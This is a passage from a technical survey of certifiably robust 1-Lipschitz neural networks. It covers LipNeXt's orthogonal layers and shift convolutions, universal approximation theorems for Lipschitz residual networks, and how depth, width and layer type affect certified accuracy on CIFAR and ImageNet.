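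Without the shift, $R^\top$ and $R$ would cancel. With $R$, the block learns which combinations of channels to shift instead of always shifting the same ones.

The absolute value is not slope-restricted, so it could not go inside the branch of a convex potential layer or an SLL. Here it follows an orthogonal map and only needs to be 1-Lipschitz. Applied to half the channels, it can replace MinMax. For example, rotating the pair $(1, 3)$ by 45 degrees gives $(-2, 4)/\sqrt{2}$. Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives $(3, 1)$, the same pair sorted. With the absolute value applied to three quarters of the channels, the network certified 73.2% of CIFAR-10 at 36/255, compared with 72.7% with MinMax.

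After the last block, l2 pooling replaces each channel's feature map with its l2 norm, so a channel with the values 3 and 4 at two positions becomes 5. This is 1-Lipschitz because the norms of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between them. Pooling discards the pattern within each channel, so different maps with the same norm give the same output.

**Training on the orthogonal matrices.** Earlier designs train a free matrix and convert it to an orthogonal one at every step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson train $R$ and $M$ directly. An ordinary gradient step would make them non-orthogonal, so the update multiplies instead of adding:

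$$X \leftarrow X\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{\eta}{2}A\big), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(X^\top G - G^\top X\big)$$

where $G$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $A$ is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. The practical version uses Adam's running averages in place of the raw gradient. The paper's pseudocode omits the step that makes the update skew-symmetric, so an implementation has to take that step from the formula.

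The matrix exponential is slow to compute, but large networks train with small learning rates, so the updates are small and the first few terms of the exponential's series are enough. If an update's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, the optimizer stops after the squared term. Such a step can stretch a vector by at most about two parts in ten million, but the errors accumulate, so the optimizer replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per epoch. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

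### Why a norm-preserving depthwise convolution is a shift

A depthwise convolution greatly reduces computation by applying a separate small kernel to each channel. It was the obvious candidate for spatial mixing in LipNeXt, but it can preserve the norm of its input only by moving pixels.

Take a kernel with two entries, $a$ and $b$. If the input is 1 at one pixel and 0 elsewhere, the output contains $a$ and $b$, so preserving length requires $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. If the input is 1 at two neighbouring pixels, its squared length is 2. The output is $a$, $a + b$, $b$, with squared length

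$$2(a^2 + b^2) + 2ab = 2 + 2ab$$

Preserving length therefore requires $ab = 0$, so one entry is zero and the other is 1 or −1. The same argument rules out longer kernels with more than one nonzero entry. If the two 1s in the input are as far apart as the kernel's first and last nonzero entries, the two copies of the kernel in the output overlap at a single pixel. This adds twice the product of those entries to the squared length of the output, and that product is not zero. In two dimensions, the argument works with the entries ordered row by row.

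The overlap argument holds when each side of the feature map is at least $2k - 1$ pixels for a $k \times k$ kernel, or 5 pixels for a 3 × 3 kernel. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves the norm of every input but is not a shift, because its copies overlap at both ends. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson state the theorem without this size condition. Their proof uses only the facts that the entries must sum to 1 or −1 and their squares must sum to 1, and this kernel satisfies both. The gap does not affect the network's certificate, since a shift is always orthogonal.

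The restriction applies only to kernels that treat each channel separately. BRO convolutions mix channels and spatial positions together, so they can be orthogonal without being shifts. LipNeXt gets the same kind of mixing by placing channel matrices around the shift.

### ImageNet results

The table compares the designs at radius 36/255, with accuracies in percent.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
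|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | none | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| LiResNet with Cholesky layers | 83M or 98M | 2 million | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| BRONet | 86M | none | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86M | 2 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1B | none | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | none | 57.0 | 41.2 |

The larger LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither is trained with generated images. It leads the BRONet trained with generated images by 0.5 points, while the smaller LipNeXt trails that BRONet by 0.4 points. Generated images added about 3 points to both BRONet and the retrained LiResNet. A similar gain would take LipNeXt to about 44%, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson did not train it on ImageNet with generated images.

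The count of 51 million parameters for the original LiResNet comes from the *LipNeXt* paper, which lists the version with Cholesky layers at 83 million. Lai and colleagues count 98 million for that version on ImageNet and 83 million on CIFAR, so 98 million is probably the right figure here. The 2 billion for LipNeXt counts stored numbers, but an orthogonal matrix of size $C$ has only $C(C - 1)/2$ degrees of freedom, so about half of them are free. That is still more than ten times BRONet's total.

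LipNeXt trains faster than its size might suggest. On eight H100 GPUs, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the 1-billion-parameter version, 10.5 for BRONet and 5.3 for the original LiResNet. LipNeXt needs only matrix multiplications and shifts, so it can train in the 16-bit format bfloat16. BRONet needs complex arithmetic for its Fourier transforms, and LiResNet sometimes overflowed in bfloat16.

Brau and colleagues warn that at low precision the bound of 1 depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline as well as on the certification step. The 32 blocks contain 96 multiplications by nominally orthogonal matrices. If rounding let each one stretch a vector by 0.1%, the true bound would be about 1.10, and every certified radius would be about 10% too large. Projecting the finished matrices again and certifying in higher precision would remove most of this risk.

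At radius 1, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy, against 14.2% for the original LiResNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained a separate network for each radius, so this is not the one that certified 41.2% at 36/255, and its clean accuracy is only 41.0%. They list no result at radius 1 for BRONet, but BRONet's best score at the much smaller radius of 108/255 was 21.6%. LipNeXt's advantage at large radii therefore looks solid, although a BRONet trained for radius 1 might narrow it.

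These standings are as of October 2026. The tutorial that Brau and colleagues published that month describes no newer design at ImageNet scale.

### What the skip path still contributes

Hu, Zou and colleagues needed a skip path to train networks of 18 blocks, but LipNeXt trains with 32 blocks and no additive skip path. Its matrices stay orthogonal during training, apart from small numerical errors, and its absolute-value activation only changes signs, so a gradient keeps its length back to the first block. Orthogonality fixes the singular values at 1, whereas LiResNet's identity term only makes them start near 1.

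Size alone does not explain LipNeXt's results. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reached certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 71.2% at radius 36/255 and 45.9% at 108/255, against 70.6% and 42.5% for a BRONet with 68 million, both trained without generated images. The networks also differ in their loss functions and optimizers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the skip connection, but a large loss in certified accuracy from removing it seems unlikely.

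LipNeXt still contains something close to a skip path. Its spatial step can be written as

$$R^\top S(Rx) = x + R^\top(S - I)Rx$$

and $S - I$ is zero on the three quarters of the channels that do not move. When Hu, Hu and Fredrikson shifted every channel, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 67.4%. They suggest that the network loses track of where features were. Folding every channel, instead of three quarters, lowered it to 72.5%, which they attribute to losing the identity mapping. Both results suggest that a network benefits from passing part of its signal through unchanged, even when gradients no longer need the help.

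The skip path in a linear layer is partly a matter of notation, as in LiResNet's linear blocks, so the remaining question is whether training should start near the identity. Training the same LipNeXt twice, with $M$ initialized to the identity in one run and to a random orthogonal matrix in the other, would test this.

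## Which functions 1-Lipschitz residual networks can represent

A 1-Lipschitz network can also lose accuracy because no choice of its weights gives the function the task needs. A class of networks is universal if, for every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region and every error ε > 0, some network in the class stays within ε of that function everywhere in the region. This definition does not limit how large that network may need to be.

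Which functions a 1-Lipschitz network can represent depends on whether the constraint applies to the whole network or to each layer. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon et al., 2022) shows that ReLU networks constrained only as a whole are universal approximators of 1-Lipschitz functions with a single output. But computing a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so certifiable designs constrain each layer instead, which can prevent them from representing some functions.

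### Linear maps

Meunier and colleagues claim in an appendix that convex potential steps cannot approximate some 1-Lipschitz linear maps at any depth. They consider linear steps $x \mapsto (I - 2S)x$, where $S$ is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so $I - 2S$ can be any symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. They claim that some matrices of spectral norm at most 1 are not products of such matrices.

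Any 1-Lipschitz linear map from a $d$-dimensional space to itself is a composition of at most $2d + 1$ allowed steps. Its matrix has a singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, with $U$ and $V$ orthogonal and $\Sigma$ diagonal. Because the map is 1-Lipschitz, the entries of $\Sigma$ lie between 0 and 1, so $\Sigma$ is one allowed step. $U$ and $V^\top$ are each a product of at most $d$ reflections. A reflection is symmetric with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so it is also one allowed step.

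Three steps are enough in any dimension. The matrix equals $(UV^\top)(V\Sigma V^\top)$, and the second factor is symmetric. In a suitable basis, the orthogonal matrix $UV^\top$ rotates some planes and keeps or flips the remaining directions. Each plane rotation is a product of two reflections, and two symmetric matrices can perform these reflections in all the planes at once.

As proof, Meunier and colleagues link to a MathOverflow question about factoring a real matrix into two Hermitian matrices, which are symmetric if they are real. The error may have come from applying a limit on products of two matrices to longer products, where it would not hold.

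A quarter turn takes two steps. The first uses $W = (0, 1)$ and flips the second coordinate, and the second uses $W = (1, -1)$ and swaps the coordinates:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

One step is not enough because its matrix is symmetric. Murari and colleagues face the same restriction when they sort three numbers, and they use three residual layers to do it.

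A ReLU unit reflects only the inputs that activate it, but a bias can keep it active on a bounded region. For inputs in the unit disc, a first layer with a bias of 1 maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, -x_2 - 2)$. The second layer needs no bias and gives $(-x_2 - 2,\; x_1)$, which is the quarter turn followed by a shift of −2 in the first coordinate. A later bias can remove the shift. No fixed bias works for the whole plane, but pixel values are bounded, so this doesn't limit an image classifier.

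### Folding with ReLU

Anil and colleagues showed that a plain ReLU network with norm-constrained weights cannot represent $|x|$. Neumayer and colleagues proved the stronger result that such a network with one output has at most one linear piece with a gradient of norm 1.

The reason is easiest to see for a single input. Suppose the network has slope 1 or −1 at two points. No later layer can lengthen a change that an earlier one has shortened, so at both points every first-layer unit with a nonzero weight must be active. A ReLU unit is active on a half-line, so these units are also active everywhere between the two points, and the first layer is linear there. The same argument then applies to each later layer in turn. The network's graph is therefore a straight line between the two points, so the network cannot represent $|x|$.

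A convex potential layer avoids this because its skip path carries the input when the unit is inactive. With $W = -1$, no bias and the full step of 2, it computes

$$x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$$

The slope is 1 where the unit is inactive and 1 − 2 = −1 where it is active. In $d$ dimensions, the layer with $W = -I$ takes the absolute value of every coordinate. A final linear layer with all weights equal to $1/\sqrt{d}$ then gives a function with $2^d$ linear pieces, each with a gradient of length 1. For $d = 2$, its graph is an upside-down pyramid with four faces.

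Classifiers need functions like this, because the ideal score for a certificate has slope 1 almost everywhere.

### The universality theorems

In 2025, Murari and colleagues proved the first universal approximation theorems for 1-Lipschitz residual networks. Their layers have the form

$$x - \tau W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \|W\| \le 1, \quad 0 \le \tau \le 2$$

where $W$ can have any number of rows. Rescaling the weights turns any convex potential layer with ReLU into this form, whether it uses the full step or a shorter one.

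The first theorem covers networks in which an affine map $Q$ lifts the input to $h$ dimensions, a stack of these layers follows, and an inner product with a unit vector gives a single output. If the width $h$ and the depth can grow without limit, these networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output arbitrarily well, and they can represent the piecewise linear ones exactly.

One proof of universality uses a theorem by Anil and colleagues that any class of 1-Lipschitz functions is universal if it contains the affine ones and is closed under maxima and minima. To prove the theorem, take a 1-Lipschitz target $f$ and a point $p$. For every other point $y$, some affine 1-Lipschitz function equals $f$ at both $p$ and $y$, and it stays above $f - \varepsilon$ near $y$. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the region, so the maximum of the corresponding functions is above $f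 - \varepsilon$ everywhere and still equals $f$ at $p$. Taking the minimum of these maxima over finitely many points $p$ then brings the result below $f + \varepsilon$ everywhere.

Residual layers can compute maxima and minima because MinMax is a convex potential layer. To take the maximum of two networks, one runs them side by side and adds a layer that compares their outputs.

The second proof is more explicit. Every piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of affine functions. Consider the zigzag

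$$N(x) = \max\{\min\{x + 1,\, -x\},\; x - 1\}$$

which rises with slope 1 up to $x = -\tfrac12$, falls with slope −1 up to $x = \tfrac12$, and then rises again. The lifting map computes the three affine functions $x + 1$, $-x$ and $x - 1$, one layer takes the minimum of the first two, and another takes the maximum of that result and the third.

The drawback is that the lifting map sends $x$ to three numbers that each change at rate 1, so it stretches distances by $\sqrt{3}$. The network is still 1-Lipschitz, but certifying it layer by layer would give a bound of $\sqrt{3}$ and radii 1.73 times too small. With $n$ affine functions, the bound can reach $\sqrt{n}$.

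The theorem handles this by admitting only networks whose overall function is 1-Lipschitz, a property that is hard to check. Murari and colleagues suggest leaving the lifting map unconstrained during training and penalizing gradients longer than 1 at sampled inputs. This does not certify that the network is 1-Lipschitz, because the gradient could be longer than 1 at other inputs.

### Fixing the width

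Their second theorem removes this problem and keeps the width at $d + 3$ for inputs with $d$ dimensions. The hidden state consists of a copy of the input and three numbers, here called slots. The residual layers sort the first two slots, and linear maps between the layers rearrange the slots and use the copy to compute new affine functions of the input. The table shows the computation of $N(x)$ at $x = 1$.

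| Step | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Copy of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting map computes $x + 1$ and $-x$ | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Residual layer puts the larger number first | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear map moves the smaller number to slot 1 and computes $x - 1$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Residual layer puts the larger number first | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Slot 1 now holds $N(1) = 0$. The third slot is idle here. In longer formulas, it stores the largest minimum found so far.

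Without the linear maps, the network would have to compute all the affine functions at the start, so its width would grow with their number. Murari and colleagues note that the networks might not be universal without these maps, but they have not proved this.

The linear map in the table uses the copy of $x$ twice, so it stretches some distances by √2. The network is still guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz, because the bound can be proved for each slot separately. The absolute values of the weights in each row of a linear map sum to at most 1 (for the copy, we use the spectral norms of the blocks), so if every slot is a 1-Lipschitz function of the network's input before the map, every slot still is after it. Sorting preserves this property, and so does the readout, whose weights also have absolute values that sum to at most 1.

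Standard convex potential networks use a lifting map of norm 1, such as padding with zeros. Murari and colleagues acknowledge that neither theorem covers these networks.

Both theorems are also limited to networks with one output. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove that networks with a free lifting map can approximate any 1-Lipschitz target, but the approximating network need not be 1-Lipschitz. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) uses GroupSort networks to solve differential equations and requires only that each output be Lipschitz on its own, which is a weaker property. With $d_1$ outputs, the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector can then be $\sqrt{d_1}$ times larger.

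A classifier needs a larger margin for certification if each logit is only 1-Lipschitz on its own, because a perturbation of size ε may lower one logit by ε and raise another by ε. Certifying a radius of 36/255 then requires a margin of 0.28, compared with 0.20 if the whole network is 1-Lipschitz.

### How large the network must be

The theorems give network sizes only for representing piecewise linear functions exactly. If the function's formula contains $n$ affine functions, the first construction has width $n$, and the second has width $d + 3$ and about $n$ residual layers. Murari and colleagues do not say how $n$ grows as the allowed error shrinks.

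The proof suggests that the required network size can be very large. It interpolates the target on a mesh so fine that every input lies within ε/2 of a mesh point. For the space of CIFAR-10 images and an error of 0.1, a volume comparison shows that the mesh needs more than $10^{7000}$ points. Real images fill only a tiny part of that space, and a trained network need not follow the construction, so this number is a poor guide to the size a classifier needs in practice.

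Ordinary networks with two layers are already universal, but *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) points out that nobody had proved this for Lipschitz networks of any fixed depth. It illustrates the problem by fitting one simple function, the half gable, with sorting networks of two and three layers. The two theorems of Murari and colleagues leave open whether a fixed depth is enough for residual networks, because both let the depth grow.

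### When every layer is 1-Lipschitz

Running two networks side by side can increase the Lipschitz constant by a factor of up to √2 in the l2 norm, because it duplicates the input. Anil and colleagues avoided this increase when they proved that GroupSort networks are universal. They constrained the weights in the maximum norm, which is a vector's largest absolute entry and so does not change when the input is duplicated. Neumayer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that not even partial universality results were known for weights constrained in the spectral norm.

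*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* proves that if every layer is 1-Lipschitz in the l2 norm, a network with MinMax activations cannot represent the zigzag $N(x)$ on the whole line. The same holds for every activation with two linear pieces, including ReLU and the absolute value.

The proof uses the absolute value, which can stand in for the other activations. Let θ be the rate at which the input to the first unit that folds its input changes with $x$, and let $x_0$ be the point where the fold occurs. The unit has the same output at $x_0 + s$ and $x_0 - s$, so the squared distance between the hidden states at these points is at most $(1 - \theta^2)(2s)^2$. Later layers cannot increase this distance. But the ratio of $N(x_0 + s) - N(x_0 - s)$ to $2s$ approaches 1 as $s$ grows, so θ must be zero. Therefore no unit can fold, and the network is linear.

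Convex potential layers with ReLU have the same limit. Far enough out on the line, each unit whose input depends on $x$ is active on exactly one side. Let $v$ be the direction in which the layer's input moves as $x$ changes. Over a long distance, a layer with step $h$ then acts on $v$ like the matrix $I - \tfrac{h}{2}W^\top W$, which shortens $v$ unless $Wv = 0$, meaning that no unit's input depends on $x$. So a network with convex potential layers still needs a map that stretches distances to represent $N$ on the whole line, and both constructions of Murari and colleagues include one.

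The argument is weaker on a bounded interval. Between −3 and 3, the average slope of $N$ is only 2/3, which leaves room for some folding. In an experiment on this interval, three-layer networks of width 40 with MinMax or absolute value activations failed to fit $N$ after 1,000 epochs. The experiment tested training, so it does not prove that no such network exists.

The paper's remedy is the N-activation, a zigzag with two learned thresholds. The network sets the slope on one interval by splitting $x$ into $\alpha x$ and $\beta x$ with $\alpha^2 + \beta^2 = 1$, applying the zigzag to $\beta x$, and recombining the parts with the same weights. The slope is then $\alpha^2 - \beta^2$ between the thresholds (0.28 when $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.6$) and 1 elsewhere. Further zigzags turn rising stretches into falling ones. A network of width 2 can represent any piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function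 of one variable with $k$ kinks using $k + 5$ linear layers. This result does not extend to functions of several variables.

Neumayer and colleagues had already proved that learned piecewise linear activations (splines) with three pieces are as expressive as any elementwise 1-Lipschitz activation and, with spectral-norm constraints, at least as expressive as GroupSort.

The extra expressive power has had little effect on certified accuracy. Replacing MinMax with the N-activation raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by at most 0.9 points, and did so in seven of nine combinations of layer type and dataset. In networks of convex potential layers, the gains were 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 0.1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on TinyImageNet.

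### Why invertible blocks cannot fold

A residual block with Lip(f) < 1 is invertible, so it never maps two different inputs to the same output, as a fold does. In one dimension, such a block is an increasing function, and so is any stack of them. Since $|x|$ falls from 1 to 0 between −1 and 0, every increasing function differs from it by at least 0.5 somewhere on that interval.

These blocks cannot represent reflections either. The Jacobian $I + J_f$ of an invertible block has a positive determinant, because $I + tJ_f$ stays invertible as $t$ goes from 0 to 1 and its determinant starts at 1. A reflection has determinant −1, so no number of blocks can produce one. They can represent rotations, but a single block can only rotate the plane by less than 60 degrees. This is because the branch for a rotation by θ has Lipschitz constant $2\sin(\theta/2)$, which reaches 1 at 60 degrees. A half turn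 therefore takes four blocks.

With extra dimensions, a network of invertible blocks can compute functions that fold the input, such as $|x|$. If a zero is appended to the input, the branch $f(x_1, x_2) = (0,\; 0.9|x_1|)$ gives an invertible block that maps $(x, 0)$ to $(x,\; 0.9|x|)$. A final layer can then divide the second coordinate by 0.9 to get $|x|$. The quick bound for this network is 1.9/0.9, or about 2.1, while a single convex potential layer computes the same function with a bound of 1.

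## What depth and width do to certified accuracy

If the layers of a 1-Lipschitz network shrink the differences that separate classes, the certified radius is too small, and the losses compound with depth. To keep half of its possible radius, a 12-layer network can lose at most 5.6% per layer. With 36 layers the limit is 1.9%, and with 1,000 layers it is 0.07%.

Such a deep network can still train and classify well while having almost no certified accuracy. Its prediction depends only on which logit is largest, so dividing all the logits by 100 does not change its clean accuracy. Small gradients need not stop training, since the Adam optimizer divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size.

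### Decay at the start of training

Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, calculated how fast a signal fades in networks with random weights. They studied plain networks that use the linear forms of AOL and SLL layers, with ReLU after each one. Let $v_l$ be the variance of the signal before the activation in layer $l$. For a layer with $n$ inputs, weights $w$ and biases $b$,

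$$v_l = \tfrac{n}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(w)\,v_{l-1} + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

The factor of 1/2 comes from ReLU, which sets half of the values to zero. Ordinary networks use Kaiming initialization, with zero biases and a weight variance of $2/n$, so that $v_l = v_{l-1}$.

The scaling in AOL and SLL cancels this choice. These layers divide column $i$ of $W$ by $\sqrt{T_{ii}}$, and $T_{ii}$ grows with the square of the weights, so random weights ten times larger give exactly the same layer. For a wide square layer with Gaussian weights and no biases, the formula of Juston and colleagues is close to

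$$v_l \approx \frac{v_{l-1}}{2 + 2\sqrt{2n/\pi}}$$

Two random columns overlap only slightly, but each row sum adds the absolute values of $n - 1$ such overlaps, and their total outweighs the column's length. At width 256, the variance falls by a factor of about 27 per layer. Uniform or Laplace weights don't help, because their scale cancels in the same way.

In a plain ReLU network with random weights, each layer with a 1-Lipschitz matrix keeps at most half of the variance, because the matrix's rows have length at most 1 and so $n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is at most 1. Even with orthogonal matrices, 20 ReLU layers shrink a typical signal to about a thousandth of its length. MinMax avoids this loss because it only reorders its inputs.

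Juston and colleagues found that random biases of the right variance restore the forward signal's variance to about 1 but don't help the gradient, which kept shrinking in a test with 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. The biases don't improve a certificate either. They are the same for every input, so they cancel when one input's signal is subtracted from another's, and the difference shrinks as fast as it would without them.

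They left residual networks to future work, but a rough calculation shows how much difference the skip path makes. It uses the same Gaussian weights in the residual layer $x - 2WT^{-1}\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x)$ and tracks a small input difference in a random direction.

| Width | Length kept per plain layer | Length kept per residual layer | After 12 plain layers | After 12 residual layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
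| 256 | 19% | 93% | about 2 billionths | 44% |
| 4,096 | 10% | 98% | about 1 trillionth | 80% |

Widening the layers speeds up the decay in the plain network and slows it down in the residual one. In the residual network, widening increases $T_{ii}$, which weakens the branch and brings the layer closer to the identity. The drawback is that a wide residual layer barely changes its input at initialization.

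Training reverses much of the initial decay. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson cite experimental evidence that AOL, SLL and convex potential layers end up nearly orthogonal after training. The initial decay therefore mainly affects how quickly training starts, or whether it starts at all. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* also stresses initialization, since most 1-Lipschitz networks lack the skip paths and normalization layers that help prevent vanishing gradients. Its activations start as the absolute value on every other channel and the identity on the rest, which preserves the gradient's length.

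### Convex potential networks

Meunier and colleagues trained their networks in four sizes. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at radius 36/255 and training time on CIFAR-10.

| Size | Convolutional layers × channels | Dense layers × units | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 20 × 45 | 7 × 2,048 | 62.3 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| M | 30 × 60 | 10 × 2,048 | 63.3 | 31.1 | 40.0 |
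| L | 90 × 60 | 15 × 4,096 | 63.9 | 31.8 | 93.4 |
| XL | 120 × 70 | 15 × 4,096 | 64.4 | 33.4 | 163 |

The largest network scored 2.1 points higher than the smallest on CIFAR-10 and took more than seven times as long per epoch. At radius 108/255, the difference was only 0.8 points. Since most steps in the table change depth and width together, the results do not show which of the two helped.

The gain also depends partly on the training recipe. When Meunier and colleagues used batches of 64 images instead of 256, the gain from S to XL shrank to 1.3 points, and L and XL tied at 64.2%. Larger networks gained more accuracy under attack than certified accuracy, as expected if the extra layers made the certificates looser.

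In a separate experiment, Meunier and colleagues trained much deeper networks, with 100, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000 convolutional layers, each with 30 channels. They used no batch normalization, dropout or gradient clipping. All the networks trained, though the deepest took a few epochs to start improving. Greater depth did not improve accuracy on this task.

They reported only clean accuracy for these networks, so the experiment shows that gradients survive 1,000 layers but doesn't show whether margins do. A certificate at that depth would also need extremely accurate spectral norm estimates. If every estimate were 0.01% too low, the product bound would rise from 1 to about 1.5.

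### Linear residual networks

Hu and colleagues varied depth and width separately in LiResNet. The first table shows certified accuracy in percent at 36/255 for networks with 256 channels.

| Blocks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.5 | 37.2 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 66.3 | 37.8 | 30.3 |
| 18 | 66.6 | 38.0 | 30.6 |
| 24 | 66.8 | 38.2 | 30.7 |
| 30 | 66.9 | 38.4 | 30.6 |
| 36 | 66.9 | 38.3 | 30.4 |

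The second table shows the same measure for networks with 12 blocks.

| Dataset | 64 channels | 128 channels | 256 channels | 512 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 38.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 28.7 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 30.6 |

Most of the benefit of depth came by 18 blocks, and certified accuracy on TinyImageNet dropped slightly after 24. Doubling the width still added about half a point at 512 channels, but it quadruples the number of weights in each convolution. Either tripling the depth or doubling the width of a network with 12 blocks and 256 channels brought certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 66.9%.

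The network with 12 blocks and 256 channels scores 30.3% on TinyImageNet in one table and 30.0% in the other, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence. The plateau is more reliable, since it appears on all three datasets.

Depth helped LiResNet more than it helped plain and conventional residual networks, but going from 6 to 36 blocks raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 1.4 points.

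### LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes

In 2026, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson repeated the experiment at a much larger scale. They trained LipNeXt on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, chosen at random, and certified at radius 1. LipNeXt's parameter count is proportional to depth and to the square of width, so doubling the depth or multiplying the width by about 1.41 doubles it. The table matches the depth and width sweeps by parameter count.

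| Parameters | Depth 32, width varied | Certified | Width 2,048, depth varied | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | 1,024 | 22.9 | 8 | 22.4 |
| 128M | 1,456 | 24.5 | 16 | 24.7 |
| 256M | 2,048 | 26.2 | 32 | 26.2 |
| 512M | 2,896 | 28.2 | 64 | 26.9 |
| 1B | 4,096 | 30.0 | 128 | 26.8 |

Up to 256 million parameters, adding depth and adding width improved certified accuracy about equally. Beyond that, each doubling of the parameter count by widening the network still added about 2 points, while the first doubling by deepening it added 0.7 points and the next added nothing.

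The third sweep held the size at 1 billion parameters.

| Depth | Width | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1 | 28.9 |

Depth 32 did best, but only by 0.4 points over depth 64. The network with depth 128 and width 2,048 appears in both sweeps with different results, 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson do not explain the difference. If 28.9% is right, going from depth 64 to 128 gained 2 points and accuracy does not plateau. Depth 32 is the best choice at 1 billion parameters with either result.

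If the plateau is real, gradient shrinkage does not explain it, because LipNeXt's blocks preserve the gradient's length at any depth. The cause could be the optimization or the limits of 2,048 channels. A wider network also gives its classifier more features, because LipNeXt's final pooling step outputs one number per channel. An experiment that varied block width and the number of final features separately could distinguish their effects.

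Scores are much higher on the 400-class subset than on all of ImageNet. The network with depth 32 and width 4,096 reached 30.0% certified accuracy on the subset and 21.1% on the full dataset. Doubling its size to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 on the full dataset.

### Layer type, data and recipe

Papers that introduce a new layer usually also change the network's size, the loss and the length of training. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson reprint scores from Lai and colleagues that come closer to a controlled comparison. All seven networks were trained with generated images and have 59 to 83 million parameters. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

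| Layer | Parameters | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 59M | 76.4 | 52.2 | 47.6 |
| Cholesky | 68M | 76.6 | 53.3 | 47.4 |
| SLL | 83M | 76.8 | 53.3 | 47.6 |
| Cayley | 68M | 77.7 | 54.3 | 48.7 |
| Ordinary layers, norms controlled by the loss | 83M | 78.1 | 54.2 | 48.9 |
| Skew orthogonal | 83M | 78.2 | 54.1 | 48.9 |
| Block reflector | 68M | 78.3 | 54.5 | 49.1 |

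LOT, a 2022 design, makes a matrix $A$ orthogonal by multiplying it by $(AA^\top)^{-1/2}$. The best and worst layers differ by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson do not say whether the seven networks used the same training recipe, so some of this small difference may not come from the layers.

Certified accuracy with each type of layer has risen by far more than the layer types differ from each other. An older, smaller Cayley network certified 61.4% of CIFAR-10, 16.3 points less than the one in the table. Skew orthogonal layers gained 15.6 points. SLL gained 12.0, although the SLL network in the table is much smaller than the older one, which had 236 million parameters. The gains must come from the data, the loss and the rest of the network. In the follow-up to LiResNet, generated images alone added 8.9 points.

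In the newer comparison, SLL trails the ordinary layers by only 1.3 points, but the gap was larger in an earlier test. In 2023, Hu and colleagues replaced the linear residual layers in their 12-block, 512-channel network with SLL layers, and certified accuracy at 36/255 dropped from 66.9% to 59.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.3% to 30.2% on CIFAR-100. They concluded that the older SLL network's high score came mainly from its size.

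The coding error reported in the SLL erratum does not explain the low score. The error inflated certified accuracy, so if the 2023 test used the faulty code, correcting it would lower the 59.5% further.

The training recipe is a more likely cause. Between the two comparisons, the accuracy of the network with ordinary layers rose by 11.2 points, from 66.9% to 78.1%, with better data, extra dense layers and other changes. SLL rose by 17.3 points, so about 6 points depend on how SLL responds to the recipe. The slow start of wide residual layers may contribute, since an SLL layer with 512 channels and random weights is close to the identity and may need a different learning rate or more training before it has much effect. Nobody has published an experiment that trains both layers with and without each change, which would settle the question.

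Changing the type of block can matter more when its Lipschitz bound is loose. Hu and colleagues replaced LiResNet's blocks with three versions of a Transformer block.

| Mixing between positions | Network at each position | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed learned matrix | Linear residual layers | 63.3 | 36.5 |
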